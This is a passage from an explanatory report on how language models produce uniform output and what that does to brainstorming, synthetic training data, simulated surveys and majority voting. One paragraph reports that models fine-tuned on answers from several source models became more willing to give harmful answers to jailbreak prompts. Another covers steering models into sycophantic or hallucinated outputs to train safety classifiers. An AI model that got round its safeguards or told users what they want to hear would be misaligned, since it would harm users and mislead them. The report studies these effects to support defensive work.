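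A company can lose the whole benefit of using the model if a rival launches the same idea. Average purchase intent was 49.3% for ideas from GPT-4 with examples and 40.4% for the students' ideas. If two companies launch the same GPT-4 idea and split its buyers equally, each gets about 25%, well below the 40.4% for a student idea that no rival launches. On these assumptions, GPT-4 and student ideas do equally well on average when the chance of a rival launching the same GPT-4 idea is about 36%. This calculation is simplified, because purchase intent is not market share and student ideas can also be duplicated, but it shows that one company's best choice depends on what the others do.

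Companies rarely send identical prompts, since one may describe its factory and another its customers. Kirk and colleagues found that preference tuning reduced variety across responses to different prompts less than variety among responses to the same prompt. Companies can also choose different vendors, although models from different vendors often give similar answers. Terwiesch and colleagues warn that widespread use could make companies' ideas converge, but they did not study competing companies, so the size of the effect in a market is unknown.

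### People who brainstorm with a model

Nobody edited or selected the GPT-4 product ideas before the raters saw them. In practice, people often choose among a model's suggestions, change them and add their own. This could restore some variety, but it could also lead people towards the same suggestions.

In an early experiment on creative writing, Doshi and Hauser (2024) gave some writers access to story ideas from GPT-4. These writers produced better short stories than those who worked alone, but their stories were more similar to one another. Although GPT-4 is now an old model, the result influenced much of the later research.

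Axios' *Study* (2025) describes research in which people invented a toy that used a brick and a fan, with or without ChatGPT. Among the ideas from ChatGPT users, 94% had overlapping concepts. The research was a reanalysis of data that Lee and Chung had published in 2024, and three of its researchers also worked on the student product study. Terwiesch and colleagues acknowledge that Lee and Chung designed their tasks to measure individual creativity rather than the variety of a group's ideas.

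*Does generative AI make us think alike?* (de Rooij and Biskjaer, 2026) provides the broadest evidence, combining 61 results from 19 studies. *Real-world evidence shows generative AI is making human creative output more uniform* (Dolan, 2026) reports that every study compared people using generative AI with people working without it, and that the search covered work published from 2022 to early 2026. The results therefore mix several generations of models. They cover writing and visual art as well as brainstorming.

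People who used AI produced work that was more alike, but the average effect was small. The conference version of *Generative AI Makes Creative Output More Homogeneous* (2026) reports d = 0.334, a difference of about a third of a standard deviation between the two groups' averages. If the similarity scores follow bell curves, a piece made with AI would be closer to the rest than a piece made without it about 59% of the time, compared with 50% if there were no difference.

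Terwiesch and colleagues found mostly much larger effects for model ideas, from 0.38 to 5.5, but the figures aren't directly comparable. They scored each idea by its average similarity to all the others in its group. Averaging leaves little variation between ideas, which makes d larger because d is measured in units of that variation. The gap is therefore only tentative evidence that human involvement preserves a good deal of variety.

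Product brainstorming is probably affected more than the overall average suggests. De Rooij and Biskjaer found the strongest effect in tasks with a defined problem, such as improving public transport, and a weaker one in open-ended exercises, such as listing uses for a paperclip. One explanation is that a specific problem has fewer obvious solutions, so people who ask a model for help are more likely to get the same ones.

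The effect also appeared outside the laboratory, in comparisons of essays and artworks from before and after AI tools became common. People's ideas also seemed to stay more alike on later tasks they did without AI. If that holds up, asking people to think alone after a session with a chatbot would not fully solve the problem. But Dolan reports that both findings come from small groups of studies, and that the researchers call the second preliminary.

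### Is another person a better partner?

Comparing AI users with people working alone leaves out the option of brainstorming with another person. Clin Lai, Roger Beaty and two colleagues tested this with 208 participants in *Creative or Uncreative Partner*. They randomly assigned participants to work with another person (68 pairs) or with GPT-4o, a 2024 model (72 people). The partners took turns listing unusual uses for objects and writing short stories.

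The sessions with GPT-4o initially looked more productive. McAuliffe's *Q&A* (2026), an interview with Lai and Beaty, reports about 12 uses per object for these sessions and about 10 for human pairs. GPT-4o's ideas were also longer, at about 13 words each compared with three for people's. Longer answers tended to receive higher originality scores, and GPT-4o's advantage in originality disappeared once the researchers corrected for length.

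Human pairs produced a wider range of ideas than people working with GPT-4o. Some of that difference is expected, since the same model took part in all 72 AI sessions while every human pair brought two different people. But when the researchers compared only the participants' own ideas, without their partners' contributions, people who had worked with another person still had more varied ideas. Working with GPT-4o had therefore also narrowed the ideas that participants came up with themselves.

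Ideas became more different from one another over the session in both groups, but the increase was greater in human pairs, so the gap grew. Lai suggests, as one possible interpretation, that participants put in less effort when their partner was a machine. The experiment shows that GPT-4o was a worse partner than a person, but not whether it was worse than no partner, because no participants worked alone.

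How people use a model may matter as much as whether they use one. Maier, Schneider and Feuerriegel (2026), in *Partnering with Generative AI*, asked 486 people to find new uses for car sensors and to refine their ideas before submitting them. In one version, a model rewrote the idea. In two others, the model only asked questions or offered tips, and the participant did the rewriting. A control group had no model.

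Automotive experts rated the quality of the submitted ideas, and the researchers measured variety with embeddings. Rewriting by the model raised quality substantially but made the ideas more alike. Questions and tips also raised quality, without reducing variety. A second experiment, in which 640 people developed product ideas, supported these conclusions. Participants whose ideas the model had rewritten were less likely to feel the ideas were their own, which could matter to a company that needs someone to turn an idea into a finished product.

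## Does it spoil generated training data?

Developers train models on generated text, called synthetic data, when real examples are scarce, private or expensive to label. People who brainstorm with a model can skip repeated ideas, but a model trained on synthetic data learns from every copy. Low response diversity can spoil the data, but not every kind of variety helps. In some experiments, more variety made no difference or made the trained model worse.

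Suppose a travel company is about to launch a chatbot and needs a classifier that recognises what customers want, such as changing a booking. It has no customer messages yet, so it gives a language model a definition of each type of request and has it generate thousands of example messages. A second model checks whether each message matches its label, and the company discards those that don't. A program then removes near-duplicates, and the company trains the classifier on what remains.

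If the language model keeps writing the same messages, the company pays for text that it throws away. After the copies are removed, the data still lacks the unusual requests that the model never wrote. And if every message is polite and well punctuated, the classifier may rely on that style and do badly with real customers, who write things like "cancel thurs pls".

### How many items survive duplicate removal?

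Lingo and Chhajer (2026), in *Dynamic Context Evolution for Scalable Synthetic Data Generation*, measured how often a model repeats itself over a long run. They asked GPT-5-mini for five items at a time in 200 separate sessions, which gave 1,000 items per task. They counted an item as a near-duplicate if its embedding had a cosine similarity above 0.85 with that of an earlier item. With a plain prompt, 4% of the last 250 packaging ideas were near-duplicates of one of the first 250. The figure was 8.4% for creative writing prompts and 34% for exam questions.

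Their remedy keeps track of earlier batches. A program stores the embedding of every accepted item and rejects any new item too similar to a stored one. Before each batch, it also rewrites the prompt to list the ten latest items, five items from the most crowded areas and the number of items in each category, which steers the model toward less covered areas. The table shows how many of 1,000 candidates remained with and without these prompt updates. Both versions removed duplicates and asked the model how predictable each idea was.

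| Task and model | Kept without prompt updates | Kept with prompt updates |
|---|---|---|
| Packaging ideas, GPT-5-mini | 943 | 950 |
| Creative writing prompts, GPT-5-mini | 947 | 972 |
| Exam questions, GPT-5-mini | 845 | 919 |
| Packaging ideas, Claude Haiku 4.5 | 699 | 890 |

Suppose a teacher charges $1 to check each exam question. Without prompt updates, checking all 1,000 candidates costs $1,000 and yields 845 usable questions, at about $1.18 each. Removing the duplicates first saves $155. Generating 1,000 candidates with the full method costs only about $0.50, so duplicates waste more money when people check the items.

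The share that survives also falls as the dataset grows. Imagine a model that can write 2,000 kinds of question, but gives 80% of its probability to 100 favourites and splits the rest evenly among the other 1,900. The formula for the expected number of different answers, used earlier for café names, gives the number of questions left after removing duplicates:

| Candidates | Left, model with favourites | Left, all kinds equally likely |
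|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 290 | 787 |
| 5,000 | 878 | 1,836 |
| 10,000 | 1,337 | 1,987 |

Generating ten times as many candidates with the model that has favourites yields only 4.6 times as many usable questions, and 663 kinds of question are still missing after 10,000 attempts. A developer who needs the rare kinds has to change what the model writes, because a filter can only select from questions the model has already written.

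It is less clear how well the prompt updates do this. Lingo and Chhajer report that their full method eliminated near-duplicates between early and late batches, but any version with the duplicate filter would do so, because the filter rejects the same near-duplicates that the measure counts. For packaging, only 30 of the 1,000 plainly prompted ideas were near-duplicates of an earlier one. Removing them would have left 970, more than the full method kept.

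The better argument for the updates is that they broaden the range of ideas, but the evidence depends on how large a group must be to count as a cluster. With a minimum of five ideas per cluster, the full method's packaging ideas formed 17 or 18 clusters in each of three runs, while plain prompting gave 2, 14 and 17. Removing duplicates without the updates gave 9 in a single run. With a minimum of three, plain prompting produced more clusters than the full method.

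Removing too many similar items can also do harm. When Lingo and Chhajer trained a classifier on the exam questions, the usual similarity limit of 0.85 left only 54 training examples, and the classifier's F1 score was 12.7%. (F1 combines how many cases a classifier finds with how often it is right, and 100% is perfect.) Raising the limit to 0.90 left 164 examples and gave an F1 score of 44.9%. They conclude that the first score was low because of the training set's size, not its diversity.

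The looser limit can't explain the whole increase, because the stricter one had rejected only 81 questions and there were 110 extra training examples. The way the questions fell into categories must have changed too. The model assigned its own category labels, and in the packaging run it used 707 different ones, which leaves few examples for most categories.

### Many rewrites of a few problems

Two mathematics problems can have different names, settings and numbers but need the same calculation. A duplicate filter may keep both, although a model learns little from the second. Wang and colleagues tested how much this matters by building seven datasets of about equal size from different numbers of GSM8K problems. GPT-4.1 rewrote the starting problems, and GPT-5.2 wrote the solutions. One example in the rewriting prompt turns a problem about selling clips over two months into one about packs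 of gum. The narrowest dataset used about seven starting problems with 999 rewrites each, and the broadest used about 740 with nine each.

The researchers fine-tuned a small model, Llama 3.2 1B, on each dataset and tested it on GSM8K problems it hadn't trained on. Accuracy rose with the number of starting problems and correlated closely with the datasets' diversity scores (0.97). A high correlation is not surprising, since there were only seven datasets and the researchers had deliberately varied the number of starting problems. The more useful finding is that new names and settings did not make up for a lack of different problems, even though the researchers had told GPT-4.1 to be creative and raised its temperature to 1.5.

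Wang and colleagues also made a dataset with one rewrite of every GSM8K training problem. Training on it produced higher accuracy than training on the original human-written problems, so the model's own writing was not the obstacle. A larger model, Llama 3.2 3B, showed the same result and also did well when trained on rewrites of fewer problems. Variety may therefore matter less for a model that is already more skilled.

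### Style as a shortcut

In other tasks, the generated data lacks the variety in how people write. In *The Significance of Style Diversity in Annotation-Free Synthetic Data Generation*, Abbasiantaeb, Belligoli and colleagues (2026) ran a pipeline much like the travel company's. They used conversations from a company's trip-planning chatbot and from a public dataset. GPT-4.1-mini wrote the training conversations from definitions of the requests, without human-written examples.

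They varied the conversations with an attribute table, in which each column lists the possible values of one property, such as destination, number of travellers or writing style. For each conversation, a program picks one value from each column and adds them to the prompt. A table with 20 destinations, six group sizes and eight styles gives 960 combinations, and the program controls how often each one appears. The destination the model would choose most often no longer dominates the data, but someone has to think of the right columns. Abbasiantaeb and colleagues had a language model suggest writing styles, then refined the list by hand. The list included slang, direct commands and short keyword queries.

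They trained two small classifiers, one based on Llama 3.2 1B and one on DistilRoBERTa, on 1,000 generated conversations. This table gives their accuracy in per cent:

| Attributes in the prompt | Llama, company data | Llama, public data | DistilRoBERTa, company data | DistilRoBERTa, public data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 66.0 | 74.8 | 63.4 | 79.5 |
| Topic | 71.5 | 76.6 | 59.5 | 76.4 |
| Style | 75.1 | 78.1 | 66.2 | 81.3 |
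| Topic and style | 72.2 | 77.4 | 67.1 | 78.5 |

Style attributes helped in all four cases. Topic attributes alone helped Llama but made DistilRoBERTa worse on both datasets, and adding them to style attributes lowered accuracy in three of the four cases. A diversity score would not have predicted this. On the company data, a variant of the Vendi score rated the conversations with topic attributes as more diverse than those with no attributes (9.36 against 9.21), but DistilRoBERTa was less accurate when trained on them.

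Correct labels can matter as much as variety. When the researchers removed mislabelled messages from the conversations generated without attributes, DistilRoBERTa's accuracy on the company data rose from 63.4% to 66.1%. Generating conversations with style attributes instead had raised it to 66.2%.

In another experiment, Abbasiantaeb and colleagues trained a classifier on model-written examples for two types of request and human-written examples for all the others. The average F1 score for those two types was 0.38, compared with 0.84 when every type had model-written examples. The classifier probably learned to treat the language model's style as a sign of those two requests, which doesn't work when a real customer words the same request differently.

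This is a problem for developers who want to generate examples only for their rarest categories. Generating examples for every category may be safer. In the company data, four categories had fewer than 35 human-written examples each. Llama's F1 score, averaged equally over the categories, was 0.79 when it was trained on a larger, fully synthetic set and 0.73 when it was trained on the human one. However, its overall accuracy was lower with the synthetic set, at 76.5% compared with 84.3%.

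Developers can also generate plain messages first and have another model rewrite them in a more human style. This usually worked less well than putting the style in the original prompt. One rewriting model changed what the customer was asking for in 7.4% of messages, so those messages would have the wrong label.

### One source model or several

Collecting answers from several models is another way to vary the style. In *Synthetic Eggs in Many Baskets*, Schaffelder and Gatt (2025) fine-tuned Llama 3.1 models with 8 and 70 billion parameters on answers to a broad set of questions. The answers came from people, one Llama 3.1 model, or four models from different families.

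They then measured perplexity on new human-written answers. Perplexity is lower when a model gives a text higher probability. At both sizes, models trained on four sources had lower perplexity than models trained on one, so they predicted human writing better. Training on four sources also preserved more variety of wording but had less effect on variety of meaning.

The comparison is flawed because the single source always belonged to the same family as the model being trained. In one case, the 8-billion-parameter model was trained on its own answers, from which it could learn little. A single source from another family might have worked as well as four sources, but the experiment didn't test this. Schaffelder and Gatt acknowledge that mixing sources changes other things besides diversity.

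Training on several sources did not always help. When the fine-tuned models judged pairs of news summaries, training on four sources usually reduced their preference for Llama's own summaries slightly more than training on one. But the 70-billion-parameter model preferred model-written summaries to human ones just as much after training on four sources as after training on one large source.

Mixing sources could also weaken safeguards. The researchers gave the fine-tuned models harmful requests with jailbreaks, prompts designed to get around a model's refusals. For the 70-billion-parameter model trained on several sources, answers that were both harmful and well written became more common as the source models got larger. With a single source, they became less common when a medium-sized source replaced a small one. Schaffelder and Gatt suggest that several large models, each with its own way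 of refusing, may give conflicting examples. A language model scored the answers for harm and quality, so people need to check the result.

### Does diversity predict a good safety classifier?

Developers need examples of toxic, made-up and other bad outputs to train safety classifiers to detect them, but well-trained assistants rarely produce such outputs. In *Activation Steering for Synthetic Data Generation*, Deshpande, Giyahchi and colleagues (2026) tried to generate more with activation steering, which adds a fixed vector to a model's internal activations to make a chosen behaviour more likely. They replaced the examples of bad outputs in existing training sets with steered ones, trained a classifier on each new set, and tested it on the original test data.

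The best steering settings beat ordinary prompting for unfaithful summaries and answers, hallucination and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear), but not for toxicity. Most settings did worse than prompting, with steering doing better in only 29 of the 112 main runs. Stronger steering made the chosen behaviour more pronounced, but it also made the text less coherent and usually less varied across the set.

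Deshpande and colleagues then looked for a score that could identify good settings before training a classifier. They took the harmonic mean of three measures: how clearly the text showed the behaviour, how coherent it was and how diverse it was. The harmonic mean is low if any one of these is low. The table compares how well the score predicted classifier performance with and without diversity. The ranges cover three ways of measuring diversity.

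| Behaviour | Correlation without diversity | Correlation with diversity |
|---|---|---|
| Unfaithfulness | −0.05 | 0.10 to 0.27 |
| Sycophancy | 0.38 | 0.35 to 0.43 |

Including diversity made the correlation positive for all four behaviours, but never above 0.49 in the main runs. For unfaithfulness, coherence alone did much better, with a correlation of 0.60. The combined score reached 0.62 to 0.65 in a further 24 runs, but these covered only one behaviour and one steering method. Diversity was not tested on its own, so its separate value is unknown. The results support checking diversity along with other qualities, but not choosing training data by its diversity score.

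### Starting from real documents

A developer who has real text can ask a model to rewrite it instead of inventing new text. Each output then starts from a different document, so the variety comes from the original writers. The most accurate models in the GSM8K experiment learned from one rewrite of each human-written problem.

In *Generative Data Refinement*, Jiang, Araújo and colleagues (2025) used rewriting to clean up text otherwise unsuitable for training. They had Gemini 1.5 Pro remove the toxic content from 100,000 pairs of messages from 4chan, a forum notorious for abuse, while keeping the rest. For comparison, they had the same model write 100,000 conversations from scratch.

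The rewritten messages were about as varied as the originals. The average overlap in two-word phrases between pairs of items was 0.0037 for the originals, 0.0038 for the rewrites and 0.012 for the conversations written from scratch. The rewrites also differed more from one another in meaning than the conversations written from scratch did, and had a slightly lower average toxicity score.

Jiang and colleagues also fine-tuned a smaller Gemini model on the rewritten text, and it answered 92% of quiz questions about facts from the original messages. They did not compare it with a model trained on the invented conversations, so the benefit of the extra variety remains untested.

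Jiang and colleagues estimate that, in the worst case, rewriting takes about a third of the computation needed to train a model on the same data. Developers can reuse the rewritten data for later models, and a smaller rewriting model may be good enough. After fine-tuning on 10,000 examples, one smaller model was better than Gemini 1.5 Pro at removing personal information from text. But the travel company could not use this method before its launch, because it has no customer messages to rewrite. Rewriting also keeps the gaps in the original collection, so rewritten messages from one forum won't include the views of people who never post there.

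### Training on the output of earlier models

Developers already train new models, such as Olmo 3 Think, on text from older ones. Repeating this over several generations can lead to model collapse. Schaffelder and Gatt, reviewing earlier work, describe a study by Shumailov and colleagues in which models repeatedly fine-tuned on their own output gradually lost the ability to model human text. They also cite research in which such training reduced variety of vocabulary and sentence structure more than variety of meaning.

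Rare content can disappear by chance. If one kind of question makes up 1% of a model's output and the next model learns from 200 examples of that output, there is a 13% chance that none is of that kind. If later models learn only from one another's output, that kind of question may never reappear.

Mode collapse makes the loss more systematic. Suppose each model trains on the previous model's output and produces a rare kind of question half as often as it appears in that training data. If 10% of the real questions are of this kind, the first model produces it 5% of the time, the second 2.5% and the fifth 0.3%.

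The usual reply is that developers don't have to discard their real data. Suppose that half of every later training set consists of real questions. If the latest model produces the rare kind a share s of the time, the next one produces it

½ × (½ × 10% + ½ × s)

of the time. Over many generations, this settles at 3.3%. If only a tenth of each training set is real, it settles at 0.9%. In this simplified example, real data keeps the rare kind from vanishing but doesn't bring it back to 10%.

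It also matters which categories contain real data. In the experiment with customer requests, the classifier did badly on two categories because they had only model-written examples, while all the others had human-written ones. A developer who mixes real and generated data should therefore try to include some real examples in every category, especially the rare categories.

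## What happens when models stand in for many people or make many attempts?

Unlike a training set, a simulated survey is useful only if its proportions match those in real life, because its purpose is to estimate how opinions or choices are divided among real people. Researchers and companies are interested in such surveys because asking a model is cheaper and quicker than recruiting respondents.

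Suppose a city wants residents to rate, from 1 to 10, a plan to close a street to cars. Half of them would give it a 2 and half an 8, so the average is 5. A model that answers 5 in every simulated interview gets the average right, but its answers wrongly suggest that nobody supports or opposes the plan.

Some decisions require only the average. A shop that wants to know how many packs of noodles to order for 1,000 customers can multiply the average purchase by 1,000. If it wants to know how many customers would buy a box of ten, it also needs to know how much purchases vary between customers.

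A spread that is too small also makes the results look more certain than they are. If ratings from 400 real people have a standard deviation of 2.5 points, the usual margin of error for the average is about 0.25 points. If ratings from 400 simulated people have a standard deviation of 0.5, the same formula gives 0.05. Running 40,000 simulated interviews would shrink the margin further, but the city would learn nothing more about its residents.

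### Do simulated people differ from one another?

*One fish, two fish, but not the whole sea* (Murthy, Ullman and Hu, 2025) compared simulated groups with real ones on two simple tasks. The study used ten open 7-billion-parameter models, in pairs that mostly differed in whether the model had been preference-tuned. For most pairs, the preferences came from an AI judge instead of people.

One task was to name the colour that goes best with a word, such as "chalk" or "obligation". In the original human experiment, people answered twice for each word, which makes it possible to separate variation within a person from variation between people. If everyone has the same vague idea of the colour of obligation, one person's two answers will differ about as much as two different people's answers. If people have firm but different ideas, each person's two answers will be close together while different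 people's answers are far apart. The diversity score measures the gap between the two kinds of variation.

People scored 15.82, and no model scored close to that. A model that always names the same colour scores 0. The score is imperfect because the formula takes the absolute gap for each person before averaging, so chance variation raises it even in a group that shares one vague idea.

The other task asked which of two things is more similar to a third, for example whether a finch is more like a whale or a penguin. From the answers, a statistical model estimated the probability that a group held more than one concept of each item. For people, the average probability was 0.43 for animals and 0.69 for American politicians. Most simulated groups scored far lower, and only a few models without preference tuning reached the human level. The models' answers were also generally no more varied for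 politicians than for animals, whereas people agree less about politicians.

Preference-tuned models generally gave less varied answers than their partners on both tasks. One pair based on Google's Gemma was an exception at some temperatures.

Murthy and colleagues also tried to make the simulated people differ by giving each one a persona with a race, gender, home town, age and job. As a control, they replaced the personas with unrelated text or with the same text in scrambled order. Both controls increased diversity more than the personas or a higher temperature did. A higher diversity score therefore doesn't mean that a model represents more kinds of people.

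The models are small and now old, and most commercial surveys ask about things very different from colour associations. Two studies from 2026 used newer models and more practical questions.

### Simulated shoppers

*Beyond Averages* (Moon, Kim and colleagues, 2026) compared ten models with 52 Korean shoppers in their twenties who took a survey in 2010. The shoppers were shown three brands of instant noodles under 12 promotions, such as a coupon or a free gift. For each promotion, they said whether they would buy, which brand and how many packs. The results had never been published, so they are unlikely to be in the models' training data.

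For the number of packs, the researchers measured how far the simulated answers were from the human ones using the Wasserstein distance. This is the smallest average change, in packs per answer, that would turn one set of answers into the other. They also calculated it for two artificial predictions made from the human data:

| Source of answers | Average error in mean number of packs | Distance from human answers |
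|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 0.73 | 1.81 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 1.43 | 1.47 |
| GPT-5.2 | 1.90 | 1.97 |
| Everyone buys the human average for that promotion | 0.00 | 2.67 |
| All human answers pooled, whatever the promotion | 0.58 | 0.64 |

Predicting that everyone buys the average amount gets the mean exactly right, but this prediction is further from the human answers than any of the three models. Human answers pooled without regard to the promotion are a closer match than any of the ten models. The best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, is more than twice as far from the human answers as the pooled answers are.

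Moon and colleagues' figures only partly support their explanation that the models' loss of spread is to blame. The Wasserstein distance can't be smaller than the difference between the two averages, so a wrong average raises it too. Gemini's average was off by 1.43 packs, which accounts for nearly all of its distance. Qwen3-VL-8B more clearly combines a small error in the average with a much larger error in the distribution. For two of the other models, the reported distance is smaller than the error in the average, which is impossible if both figures come from the same answers.

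The pooled answers are also a demanding standard. They require a real survey, and they lost little accuracy by ignoring the promotions, which changed people's behaviour only modestly.

When asked whether they would buy at all, people said yes about 95% of the time. Four models output "yes" every time, which is close to the human rate but leaves out everyone who would refuse. No model matched the overall purchase rate as well as the pooled human answers did.

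The models did much better on choice of brand. The best, Qwen2.5-VL-72B, reproduced the split between brands far more accurately than the pooled answers. However, each prompt stated how strongly the real respondent preferred each brand, for example 50%, 30% and 20% for three brands, so much of the variety may have come from the survey rather than the model.

Prompt format also affected the results. Listing a respondent's details as labelled fields worked better than describing the same person in a paragraph. Asking the models to reason before answering made their answers less like the human ones, and giving the reasoning a fixed structure widened the gap. Moon and colleagues suggest that writing out a justification commits a model to the answer it supports. Someone simulating a population may get more human-like results by asking only for the answer.

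### What can real survey data restore?

Abels, Fernandez Domingos and colleagues (2026) used more information from real respondents in *Improving Cross-Cultural Survey Simulation with Calibrated Value Personas*. They drew on the World Values Survey, which covers subjects such as religion, politics and family in many countries. They tested 12 models, including versions of GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3, on ten countries, including Ghana, Japan, Jordan and the United Kingdom.

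The researchers based each simulated person on a real respondent, turning some of that respondent's answers into short descriptions of their values. The model then answered other questions from the survey as that person. The researchers recorded the probability the model gave to each option, rather than sampling a single answer, and averaged these probabilities over all the personas from a country.

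For most combinations of model and country, these value personas predicted the country's average answers better than naming the country or giving demographic details. The improvement was largest for countries that the models had represented poorly, such as Ghana. A fairly small number of personas gave much of the benefit. The answers also varied more than when the prompt only named the country, but still much less than real people's answers.

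The researchers then corrected the spread mathematically. Raising the temperature widens the spread, but on a rating scale it also tends to pull the average towards the middle. To prevent this, they added a second adjustment that keeps the average where it was. If the model gives option k, with the value rₖ, a probability of pₖ, the corrected probability is proportional to

pₖ^(1/T) × exp( β × rₖ ).

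T is the temperature, and a computer finds the β that restores the original average. Here is an invented example with five options and T set to 3:

| Rating | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model's probabilities | 0.1% | 0.9% | 9.0% | 80.0% | 10.0% | 3.99 |
| After raising the temperature | 4.7% | 9.7% | 20.9% | 43.2% | 21.6% | 3.67 |
| After restoring the average | 1.9% | 5.4% | 16.0% | 45.5% | 31.3% | 3.99 |

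Abels and colleagues chose the temperature for each question using the real answers to all the other questions. This brought the spread close to the human level but left the predicted averages, and any errors in them, unchanged. They measured spread by variance, which doesn't distinguish two opposed camps from a population with a broad range of views. In the street example, a corrected model might produce the right variance without reproducing the two groups.

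The method takes its personas from real respondents and its temperature from real answers, so a pollster could use it to estimate how people who have already taken a survey would answer a new question, but not to replace the original survey. The World Values Survey is also widely studied, so the method may work less well on unfamiliar subjects.

### Trying a problem many times

Differences between samples also matter when a system attempts a hard problem repeatedly. If a program can recognise a correct answer, for example by running tests on computer code, the system can keep the first attempt that passes. The usual measure of success is pass@k, the probability that at least one of k attempts is correct. A model with a probability p of solving a particular problem has

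pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

on that problem. Researchers don't know p, so they estimate pass@k from a larger set of attempts. If 4 of 16 attempts are correct, for example, a random choice of five attempts includes at least one correct answer 82% of the time.

Near-identical attempts add little because they tend to fail together. For example, two models might each average 50% on a test with one attempt per question. The first has a 50% chance of solving each question, while the second always solves the same half and never solves the rest. With five attempts per question, the first model solves about 97% of the questions at least once, on average, but the second still solves only 50%.

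A weaker model can therefore overtake a stronger one if there are enough attempts. A model that has a 20% chance of solving each problem on any attempt does far worse on one attempt than a model that always solves the same 90% of problems and never the others. After eleven attempts at each problem, the first model will have solved more problems on average. Karouzos and colleagues cite research by Yue and colleagues (2025) in which base models overtook versions trained with reinforcement learning when both had many attempts.

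Often no program can check the answers, but majority voting doesn't need one. It collects many attempts and chooses the most common final answer, even if that answer has less than half of the votes. It works best when the wrong answers differ from one another. Suppose a model gives the right answer 40% of the time and spreads the other 60% evenly over 12 wrong answers. With 16 attempts, the right answer wins more than 90% of the time. If the model instead gives the same wrong answer the other 60% of the time, the right answer wins only about 21% of the time, so voting is worse than asking once.

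### When did voting help?

Karouzos and colleagues tested majority voting on the Olmo 3 models, with 16 attempts at each problem. On the school mathematics problems in GSM8K, voting raised accuracy by 24% for the base model but by only 0.4% for Think, the version trained to reason before it answers.

Think answered 93% of the problems correctly on one attempt and the base model 56%, so more attempts could add at most 7 percentage points for Think and 44 for the base model. If the reported gains are also in percentage points, Think achieved about 6% of its possible gain and the base model about 55%. Think's smaller room for improvement therefore doesn't explain the whole difference in gains.

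All the models found a correct answer to between 94% and 97% of the problems in at least one of 16 attempts (pass@16). For Think, that is at most 4 points more than it solved in a single attempt, so it must have failed many of the same problems every time. The base model could solve most of the problems it missed in a single attempt, but not reliably, which left much more room for voting to improve its score.

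Karouzos and colleagues attribute Think's small gain to its near-identical correct answers, which they say provide no independent evidence. But correct answers don't need to differ for a vote to succeed. Voting can help only on problems where the model's usual answer is wrong or uncertain, so the benefit depends on how much its final answers to those problems vary. Variety among correct solutions is at best an indirect sign of that variation.

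Even with this gain, the base model would reach about 80% by voting over 16 answers, well below what Think achieved with one.

Two models started with similar accuracy on algebra problems, each answering about 49% correctly on one attempt. One was Think with its written reasoning suppressed, and the other was a version of the base model trained only with reinforcement learning on mathematics. The second model had about twice as much variety among its correct answers, and voting improved its accuracy by 15%, compared with 7% for Think.

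This is better evidence that variety helps, but it doesn't isolate variety as the cause, because the models had different training and Think was working in a way it hadn't been trained for. The researchers report the same pattern on their other mathematics tasks.

Their programming results are harder to interpret. On the HumanEval tasks, Think solved 87.7% on one attempt and Instruct, the version that answers directly, solved 81.2%. With 16 attempts, Instruct solved 98.2% and Think solved 95.7%. Karouzos and colleagues attribute this reversal to Think's lack of variety, but by their own measure of average distance, Think's programs were slightly more varied than Instruct's (0.117 against 0.093). The gap at 16 attempts is only about four of the 164 tasks, and some HumanEval tasks overlap with the models' training data.

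Voting lowered accuracy for every model on TruthfulQA, a set of questions based on common misconceptions. The most common answer was often the misconception, so collecting more votes made it more likely to win. The researchers describe this as uniformity amplifying an error. But voting also harmed the base model, whose answers were almost five times as far apart on average as Think's, because variety doesn't help a vote when the most common answer is wrong.

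### Which uses benefit from uniform answers?

The narrowing that spoils a simulated survey can improve answers to questions where some responses are clearly better than others. Wu, Black and Chandrasekaran (2024) studied both effects in *Generative Monoculture in Large Language Models* by comparing model answers with human writing that was probably in the models' training data. The models they tested are now old, but the contrast between the two tasks is still useful.

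For programming, they compared solutions to 100 easy competition problems from people, GPT-4 and Claude 3 Sonnet. The models' solutions were more than twice as likely to be correct as the average human one, and they ran faster and used less memory. But the models' correct solutions used a narrower range of algorithms, and a plagiarism detector found much overlap among them and none among the human solutions.

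Someone who needs one working program benefits from this. Wu and colleagues warn that many companies using similar generated code could end up with the same security flaw, although the researchers didn't test for such flaws. As with the café names, the harm from uniformity would appear only when many users receive the same answer.

For book reviews, the narrowing removed opinions that people hold. The researchers took ten reader reviews of each of 742 books and had the models write reviews of the same books. A classifier then scored how positive each review was from 0 to 1. Readers' reviews averaged above 0.95 for 2.8% of the books, while GPT-4's reviews, written in response to a plain request, did so for 100%. Unlike correct code, a positive review isn't better than a negative one if the reader disliked the book.

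Jain, Lanchantin and colleagues (2025), in *Task-Dependent Evaluation of LLM Output Homogenization*, argue that researchers should decide what kind of variety a task needs before measuring it. They divide tasks into eight types. These examples cover six of them:

| Request | What should vary |
|---|---|
| Name the largest Spanish-speaking country | Nothing |
| Name one Spanish-speaking country | The country, among correct ones |
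| Roll an imaginary die | The number |
| Solve a mathematics problem | The method, but not the final answer |
| Explain why Isaac Newton is famous | Which facts the answer emphasises |
| Tell a riddle | The creative content |

A general measure of diversity treats all of these alike. It can count errors as variety, and it might miss the difference between two methods described in similar words.

Attempts to increase variety can also introduce errors when a question has only one correct answer. Jain and colleagues drew five answers to each question from several models, including GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4. On questions with one correct answer, higher temperatures and general requests for different answers produced about two distinct answers on average, at least one of which must have been wrong. When the prompt instead specified what should vary, the three commercial models consistently gave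 a single answer to these questions.

A model can repeat the same mistake five times, so consistent answers aren't necessarily accurate. When answers to the same question differ, the disagreement can be a useful warning that the model's answers are unreliable. But a person who asks a factual question once sees only one answer and gets no such warning.

One assistant usually has to handle all these requests, so a developer who raises the temperature for a whole chatbot to get more varied stories may also get more varied answers to factual questions. Jain and colleagues had models sort each request by type before answering. The commercial models sorted about 85% of requests correctly, and the smaller open models about half.

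## Can sampling settings or asking for several answers restore variety?

Raising the temperature makes a model's answers a little more varied, but the text tends to become incoherent before the gain gets large. Asking for many answers in one response increases variety more, but lowers quality somewhat. Verbalized sampling also asks the model for a probability for each answer, but this made little difference when other researchers compared it with asking for a plain list.

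### What temperature changes

At each step, the model gives every candidate token a probability pᵢ. At temperature T, the software replaces pᵢ with

pᵢ^(1/T) / Σ pⱼ^(1/T),

where the sum covers all the candidates and makes the new probabilities add up to 1. A temperature of 1 leaves the probabilities alone. Higher values flatten them and lower values sharpen them. At 0, the software simply takes the most likely token every time.

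Suppose a model has three possible answers to a question, with probabilities of 90%, 9% and 1%, and treat each answer as a single token:

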